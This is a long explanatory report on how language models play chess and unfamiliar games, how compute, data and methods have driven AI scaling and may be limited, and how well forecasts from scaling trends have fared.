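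The words "without search" also need qualifying. The network did not look ahead, but it had learned from an engine that did. It also had trouble finishing games it had almost won, because it rated several winning moves equally and could switch from one plan to another. So when its five best moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%, the program used Stockfish to choose among them.

Training on the moves alone, without an engine's evaluations, gives less reliable results. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) tested a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had trained this way. The model lost every game against the weakest setting of Stockfish because it kept making illegal moves. Another model, by Karvonen, played at about 2000 as White but was rated only 1301 overall. A strong engine had always played White in the model's training games, so it had seen much better moves for White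 than for Black.

### Does a model that sees only moves represent the board?

A model that predicts moves might rely on surface patterns, such as which moves often follow which, or it might keep track of the position. Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. They trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next legal move from the moves so far, without ever showing it a board or telling it the rules.

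Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict something from the numbers inside a network, in this case whether each square holds a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Probes that were themselves non-linear networks predicted the board accurately, but linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the numbers, did badly.

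A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information, and a powerful probe might compute the board position itself. Li and colleagues therefore changed the numbers inside Othello-GPT to represent a different position, for instance with one disc turned over. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that the representation affected its output, at least in the cases they tested.

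Nanda and colleagues found a simpler representation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it records each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. "Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a probe for colour has to take into account whose turn it is. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which can't do this, so the earlier linear probes had failed. The researchers got linear probes to work by training them to identify "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead. They could also alter the network's moves with a linear change to its internal numbers.

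These results show that predicting moves can lead a network to represent the position behind them. They don't show that the network plays well, because Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to make legal moves, not to win. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a version with a single layer, so a network doesn't need much calculation to represent the board this way. Large chat models may track a chessboard similarly, but their illegal moves suggest that they sometimes lose track of it.

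### Joining a language model to a chess engine

Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, a chess player that explains its moves, by joining two existing networks. One is a 240-million-parameter network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's approach. The other is a general 3-billion-parameter language model with almost no knowledge of chess. New connecting layers let the language model use what the chess network computes about the position.

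The researchers first trained these layers on questions such as which pieces could give check. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of moves for the combined model to imitate, and improved the model over seven rounds with a method similar to AlphaZero's. In each round, Queen analysed the positions after three promising moves, another language model merged these analyses into one explanation of the original position, and Queen learned to produce that explanation directly. Stockfish filtered out bad explanations.

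Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, almost 500 points above the best general model that Bhaskar and colleagues tested. The Leela network alone, without search, is rated 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). Adding language therefore lowered the rating by about 290 points. Unlike the network alone, Queen can explain its play, though it often describes chess ideas wrongly. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, Queen's explanations scored 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess ideas, while Sol's own scored 3.61.

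Queen's language model needed both its engine, a chess network, and training in how to use it. Bhaskar and colleagues trained an early version without the engine, which lost all 32 games and got 514. Another early version, which had the engine but skipped the training questions about the board, also got 514. Novaknown's headline that Queen falls to 514 when the engine is removed is wrong, because the engine was not removed from the finished model.

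### Unfamiliar and long games

A general model's main advantage should appear in games that nobody has trained it to play. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

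When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. GPT-5.5 soon got 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.18%, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Scores then rose quickly. How much they rose depended on the setup, which is the software that passes the game to the model and records what has happened.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the company's models |
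|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% (setup not stated) |

Mowshowitz reported the November scores on the standard setup. Fable 5.2's other score comes from ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't name the setup but also lists GPT-6.2 Astra at its adapted score of 100%. Fable 5.2 is ahead of Astra on the standard setup but behind it in the other column.

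The two setups differ in what they let the model remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. Suppose a model in the standard setup works out on turn 5 that one button lengthens a bar. If it doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again on turn 20.

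In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to learn because the test software discarded its reasoning and cut off the oldest part of the history. OpenAI trains and sells its models with the reasoning and older history kept or summarised. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for everyone to keep the comparison fair.

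The standard score compares models under equal conditions and includes how well they take notes, while the adapted score is a better guide to what a customer would get. Astra's 99.9% still counts as the result of a general model, because the adapted setup supplies memory but no knowledge of the games, which makes it much less specialised than Queen's chess network.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games. In the standard setup, Astra wrote its notes in a kind of improvised algebra, such as "retract10 to2" for a planned move. A third setup let it run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and moving guards. Astra learned each game while playing it, unlike AlphaZero,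 which needed millions of practice games, although Astra had already learned from a vast amount of text.

These games are easier than most real work because they have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Many smaller models still fail. For example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October.

*Pokémon FireRed* takes people tens of hours to complete, so it tests whether a model can keep making progress in a long game. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed the game using software that fed it screenshots. The web has many guides to Pokémon, so this is better evidence of persistence than of learning unknown rules.

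### Breadth, peak strength and cost

Specialised engines still play chess far better than any general model. Bhaskar and colleagues put both on one scale and limited how many positions Stockfish could examine before each move:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
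| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

Stockfish needs at most a few thousandths of a second to examine 3,000 positions. Even when it is limited to that many, its rating implies that Gemini 3.1 Pro would score only about one point in 40 games against it. Newer models have not closed the gap, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rating on the independent benchmark is within the margin of error of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

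The general models are weak partly because they play inconsistently. In ordinary positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro made a serious mistake, defined as a move that lowers the expected winning rate by at least 10%, 11% of the time. At that rate, it would make four or five serious mistakes in a game of 40 moves. Queen made them 3% of the time.

Engines are also much cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol often cost Bhaskar and colleagues more than $15 a game, or nearly 40 cents a move in a 40-move game. Gemini 4 Carbon costs about one cent a move, or 40 cents for a game of that length. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, Stockfish reached a rating of 2940 against other programs with 1.5 seconds per move. If a processor costs five cents an hour to rent, 40 moves at that speed cost less than a tenth of a cent, roughly 400 times less than with Gemini.

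Language models cost more to run than Stockfish, but they can play a wider range of games. In February 2026 the two Gemini 3 models that led Game Arena's chess table also led its table for Werewolf, in which players talk, bluff and try to identify the liars. Stockfish can't play Werewolf, and it would have to be rewritten to play an ARC-AGI-3 game. To get the best possible chess move from a general model, letting it run Stockfish works better than giving it longer to think.

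## How much progress came from compute, and can the inputs keep growing?

Language models improved as developers trained them with far more compute, but developers also found better text and methods over the same period. Each input has its own limits, so how long progress can continue depends partly on how much each one contributed.

### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI keeps the main public record of training compute. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's figures, reports that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times that of GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models alone has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

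Some developers publish how much compute they used for training, or enough detail for Epoch AI to calculate it from the numbers of parameters and tokens. Otherwise Epoch AI multiplies the training time by the number of chips, their top speed and the share of that speed that developers usually achieve, which is 30% to 50%. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that took OpenAI about 2,500 chip-days to train. Each chip could do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at 30% of top speed and would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP at 50%.

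If a model's hardware is also secret, Epoch AI can estimate its compute from its benchmark scores. It warns researchers not to use those estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because that would be circular.

According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI expects its "confident" estimates to be right within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability.

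The figure of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Astra is plausible. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each GPU can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 35% of that speed, 100,000 of them would need about four months to reach that total.

It is hard to tell whether growth has slowed, because about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Before Astra, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra came 14 months later and used less than twice as much. At fivefold growth a year, it would have used more than six times as much. Errors in the two estimates could explain much of that gap, and a larger run may be missing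 from the data.

### What better text and better methods added

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better training text from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages recommended on Reddit up to much larger sets filtered with trained classifiers.

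Researchers trained models on different combinations of training recipes and text from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss was not comparable between models trained on different text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text gave the same score with 12.0 times less compute, and the newer recipes with 3.7 times less. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new recipe helped about as much with old text as with new.

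Multiplying these gains gives about 44-fold over six years. Compute for leading language models grew about 15,600-fold over six years at Epoch AI's rate. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributed:

| Input, 2019–2025 | Growth | Share of the combined growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 15,600-fold | 72% |
| Better text | 12.0-fold | 18% |
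| Better model recipes | 3.7-fold | 10% |

This calculation is rough because it combines the compute trend for the largest models with efficiency gains in tiny ones. Astra used about 94 million times as much compute as the largest models in the experiment. Patel and Han also tested only public pretraining recipes, so the result leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning.

They expect data quality to matter less in large models. A small network has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can absorb a lot of it and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large compute budget would have to repeat it many times. But model research probably matters more than the 3.7-fold gain suggests, because much of it went into keeping very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that small runs don't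 have.

### Methods whose benefit grows with scale

The value of a better method can also depend on how much compute a developer has. Suppose an old network design's loss above the floor falls as C^−0.08 and a new design's falls as C^−0.10, where C is compute, and both perform equally at C = 1. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25. The new design is therefore C^0.25 times as efficient, an advantage that grows from 10 times at C = 10,000 to 100 times at C = 100 million without any change to the design.

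*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in the switch from LSTMs, the older design that Kaplan's team had also tested, to transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that the switch reduced the compute needed 352-fold at that scale.

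Most of the other changes they tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, gave less than a twofold gain each, and these gains did not grow with scale. In their small models, the full set of improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate results.

Gundlach and colleagues used these results to re-examine an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training text made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and the value of both changes grows with compute. A developer with a small budget would have gained less than 100-fold over the same period.

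The 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation, because the largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the figure a lot, and nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers. They also ran no experiments on the effect of training text. Their results don't conflict with Patel and Han's, because Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and so left out the biggest change in network design.

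If the value of better methods depends on compute, limits on compute would slow progress from methods as well as progress from scaling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only up to a point set by the available training compute. In that case, even if AI systems took over AI research and found much better algorithms, developers would need more compute to get the full benefit.

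Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the effect is small when companies compare each model with the one just before it. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and, a year later, a better one with 3 × 10²⁵. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. At the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, they might be 2.5 times as efficient. Most of the gain remains because the budget grew only threefold between the two models, while the comparison with LSTMs spans a decade of growth. Companies could settle this by publishing such tests.

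### How much text is left?

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to start training on nearly all of it between 2026 and 2032.

This limit may be close. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, Astra's estimated compute would train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on 56 trillion tokens. But Patel and Han say that leading models train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. With the same compute, a ratio 100 times higher would require ten times as many tokens, or 560 trillion, which is more than the whole estimated stock.

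Larger training runs also need more text. If compute grows fivefold a year and the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed, the number of tokens must grow each year by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2.

Developers can use the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published a formula for the value of repeated text in 2023, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, write as

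D̂ = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D̂ is the amount of new text that would be equally useful. R* sets how fast repetition loses its value, and Muennighoff's team found it to be about 15.4.

Suppose a developer has one trillion tokens and trains on them twice. R is then 1, and D̂ is 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−1/15.4)), or 1.97 trillion. The second pass is worth 0.97 trillion new tokens, almost as much as the first. Later passes add less:

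| Passes through the text | Value of the last pass, in new tokens | Value of all passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 trillion | 1.97 trillion |
| 4 | 0.85 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 0.39 trillion | 10.6 trillion |
| 40 | 0.08 trillion | 15.2 trillion |

By this formula, even endless repetition would be worth at most 16.4 trillion tokens. Training on all the available text four times instead of once would keep up with 2.2-fold annual growth for about 20 more months.

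Lovelace and colleagues object that the formula never lets repetition do any harm. In practice, a network that sees the same text too often overfits, which means that it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. After training hundreds of models, they found that they could predict the results better by treating repeated tokens as new in the Chinchilla formula and adding a penalty. The simplest version of the penalty is

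P · R · N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Each extra pass does twice as much harm if the model is twice as large or the developer has half as much text.

They then tested each formula's recommendation for 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For their own recommendation, they used a more flexible form of the penalty.

| Formula | Recommended parameters | Passes | Perplexity after training (lower is better) |
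|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

A developer who is short of text but has plenty of compute should therefore train a larger model for fewer passes.

Changes to training can also reduce overfitting. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times stronger than usual cut the penalty by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second technique, also training the model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, which would cover about four months of growth at 2.2-fold a year. It also requires more compute for each training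 step.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) includes the cost of new data when calculating how best to train a model. If new data is free, its formula gives roughly the same result as Chinchilla's. As data gets more expensive, the formula favors buying less and repeating it more. It also implies that any fixed amount of data has a best model size, and that a larger model will do worse even with unlimited compute.

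All of this evidence comes from small experiments. Lovelace and colleagues used at most 6 billion different tokens, and Xu and colleagues at most 400 million, while leading models train on trillions. The experiments show that repeating data can delay a shortage, but nobody has published a comparable test at the scale where the shortage would occur.

### Synthetic text and model collapse

Developers can also have models write new training text. The main objection is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. They trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before it. The models got worse with each generation and lost rare content first.

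Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a particular fact, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents from the one before. There is a 37% chance that none of those documents mentions the fact. If none does, the new model can't learn the fact, and neither can any model that trains on its output.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that no sensible developer would throw away the original text. They used a simple statistical model to compare replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to the old. If the data are replaced, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after ten generations is ten times the original. If the data accumulate, generation i adds only 1/i² as much, and the total never exceeds 1.64 times the original error. In their experiments, language models similarly collapsed when the data were replaced but not when the data accumulated.

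Accumulation prevents collapse, but it doesn't show that synthetic text teaches a model anything new. To do that, the text has to include information from outside the model. AlphaZero got that information from the rules of its games, and AlphaProof from a program that checks proofs. No such check exists for a generated essay on history, although a model can rewrite a reliable source in different words. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported in 2025 that a model trained on ten different rewordings of the same text answered 29% of factual questions correctly, compared with 24% for a model trained on the original ten times.

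Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, but they call its value a crucial question. If synthetic data adds little, pretraining will lose what they found to be its main source of efficiency gains, because curation can improve a fixed stock of text only so far.

### Chips, electricity and money

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Together, these trends would increase training compute about 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed rate.

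Epoch AI finds that longer training runs contributed about a third of that growth since 2018. It argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a competitor that started later could use better chips and methods and still finish first. On current trends, developers will reach nine months around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else makes up the difference, compute will grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold.

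The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, those runs need twice as large a share of new chips every year.

There is still room for compute to grow. Astra's 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to roughly 250,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. However, companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, and most have to share the supply with competitors.

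Electricity is more of a local problem than a global one. Epoch AI says the largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and that a site of that size takes about two years to build. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. That averages 114 gigawatts, so a one-gigawatt site would account for less than 1% of the total. But delays in connecting to the grid are holding back growth, as are shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

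Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. By Epoch AI's formula, an H100 needs almost 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so 1.5 million of them would need about 2.1 gigawatts. Colossus 2 can supply the same computing power with less electricity because it uses newer chips.

Money may run short before electricity does. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Two more years of growth at Anthropic's rate would bring its annual spending to about $640 billion. Some of this money goes to answering customers' queries, which customers pay for, rather than to training.

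Chip makers finance part of the growth. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, according to The Next Web (2026). These investments let customers buy more chips now, but they also tie Nvidia's money to the companies that have to keep buying its products. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that shortages of data or energy would slow progress by 2030, but also that progress would continue at its current rate or speed up.

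### GPT-4.5 and the price of a lower loss

An AI company may be able to afford to build a larger model and still lose money on it. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, predicted text better than GPT-4o and was more capable overall. But OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for it, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o.

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1, which it said matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many important tasks, at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that July, less than five months after releasing it. A larger model needs more compute for every token it writes, which makes each answer more expensive to produce. Reinforcement learning on a larger model also takes more compute, because the model has to write huge numbers of practice answers.

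Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI then focused on training after pretraining. Making GPT-5 larger as well would have taken more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned to scale up the later stages productively. OpenAI did so with Astra, its largest run yet. Astra was also much cheaper to use than GPT-4.5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI. GPT-4.5 was too expensive for what it could do in 2025, but better methods and chips can make large models better value.

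### Did the age of scaling end in 2025?

Ilya Sutskever argued in an interview with Patel on 25 November 2025 that AI research had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He gave these dates as accurate to within a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). Now, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*).

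The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified the claim. He expects scaling to keep improving models without stalling, but thinks that "something important" will still be missing. In his view, models need to learn more efficiently, as people do. He has a stake in the answer, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion for its own research.

Laboratories were still making training runs larger in 2026, which refutes the claim if it meant that they would stop. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the company used Astra's 100,000 GPUs for pretraining, the stage that sceptics thought had run its course, according to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that 400,000 GPUs will come online for what follows, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang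 says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Huang has a commercial interest in this growth because Nvidia sells the chips, but the growth in Anthropic's spending also suggests that training runs are still getting larger.

The claim is more plausible if it means that scale alone no longer explains progress. The largest known training run did not double in size between Grok 4 and Astra. Yet Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason before answering. Laboratories are also looking for new ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new network designs, and Demis Hassabis puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. However, research also mattered during the supposed age of scaling, which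 produced Chinchilla, reasoning models and better training text.

The 2026 results don't settle whether something important is missing. Transformer's reporter learned to drive in little more than 50 hours of supervised practice, while the self-driving company Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation. This comparison overstates how quickly people learn, because they start driving lessons after years of seeing and moving through the world. After its own long preparation, Astra needed fewer actions than a typical person to learn the games in ARC-AGI-3, but its parameters stayed fixed while it played. Sutskever's claim would be doubtful if a larger model of the same kind could also master a long and messy job, such as running a laboratory, with about as much practice as a new employee gets.

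## What can be forecast from the scaling record?

Forecasters who use the scaling record reason in steps. More compute and better data should lower a model's loss, and a lower loss should raise its benchmark scores. Higher scores should mean the model can do more useful work, which should change the economy and society. Forecasts of loss have been very accurate, but each later step adds uncertainty.

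### How well each step has held

Researchers can predict the loss of a planned training run to within about 1% from much smaller runs. A scaling law gives the loss for an amount of compute, so to estimate the best model's loss in 2028, a forecaster also has to guess how much compute companies will buy, how much of it they will use for pretraining and how far their methods will improve.

Average benchmark scores follow loss closely among models trained the same way, but scores on individual tasks are much harder to predict. Reinforcement learning weakened the relationship between loss and scores, as the large gap in scores between GPT-4o and o3 showed.

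Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model is. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real programming problems. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automatic tests. An agent that scores 70% might therefore write acceptable code for only 35% of the problems unless somebody guides it.

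Measures of output are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues from this figure that coding agents have plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Even if Kwa is right, productivity could have risen far less than the amount of code merged.

Nobody has a formula for predicting the social effects of language models from the useful work they can do. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. Large effects may come later, or may already exist in trades too small to move the national average.

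### Why games were hard to forecast from

Forecasters had no common scale for comparing game milestones, since nobody can convert a chess rating into a Dota rating. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, and OpenAI Five won at Dota 2 in 2019. Someone who had predicted all three dates correctly still could not have used them to work out when a computer would be able to draft a contract.

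A single game does have a common scale, and people used it to make forecasts. Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs had been improving by about one dan (rank) a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, also suggested ten years when *Wired* asked him in 2014. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

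The trend in Go came from programs that judged positions mainly by playing them out at random, and it broke when DeepMind added neural networks. Trends in language models could also break, in either direction. But a single measure of language models covers many tasks, which gives forecasters more evidence than the history of one game.

### How forecasts about language models turned out

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to the score they had expected by 2025.

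The scaling record available in 2021 would have misled forecasters further. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, who built the benchmark, calculated in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if existing trends continued. Minerva passed 40% with 5.4 × 10¹¹. Google had trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. The forecast failed because the earlier trend came from models that used none of these methods.

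A forecast of loss did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's loss on its own code with the formula

L = a · Cᵇ + c

where C is the training compute and c is the floor that no amount of compute can lower. OpenAI estimated the constants from models that used the same training method and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction soon after the training run began, and the final loss fell almost exactly on the curve. OpenAI controlled every part of this forecast. It had chosen the compute, the text and the network, and it only had to predict the result of one run.

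Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried in 2020 to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute training such a system might take, then estimated when someone could afford it. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in the roughly 32 years it takes to grow up and learn a profession. Evolution may have taken about 10⁴¹ operations to produce the brain. Cotra weighed these and other comparisons and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

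GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is nearly a thousand times the figure for one lifetime, but 100 trillion times smaller than the figure for evolution. Compute growth is fairly easy to extrapolate, but nobody knew where between these extremes the required compute lay, and choosing a different comparison would have moved the forecast date by decades. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had settled on a somewhat lower bar for what counts as transformative.

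Forecasts of a plateau have also fared badly. Press reports in late 2024 described disappointment with larger models, and Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. But Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI's capabilities index had already begun to rise faster in early 2024.

By Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, so people who saw a plateau were partly right about OpenAI. But the pretraining losses of 2026 are far lower, and Raschka takes them as evidence that pretraining never reached a plateau and that reinforcement learning was just getting more attention. People who predicted a general slowdown probably mistook a decision about where to use compute for a limit on what compute could achieve.

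### The loss curves of 2026

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code that was not in their training data. The table gives several of these losses, taken from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column shows the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

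| Model | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | About 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 2.40 |
| A model that began to produce major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

At a loss of 0.69, a model is on average as uncertain about the next token of code as a person guessing a coin toss.

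Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take just over five months at the new rate (0.07 / 0.156 = 0.45 years) and 3.2 years at the old rate (0.07 / 0.022).

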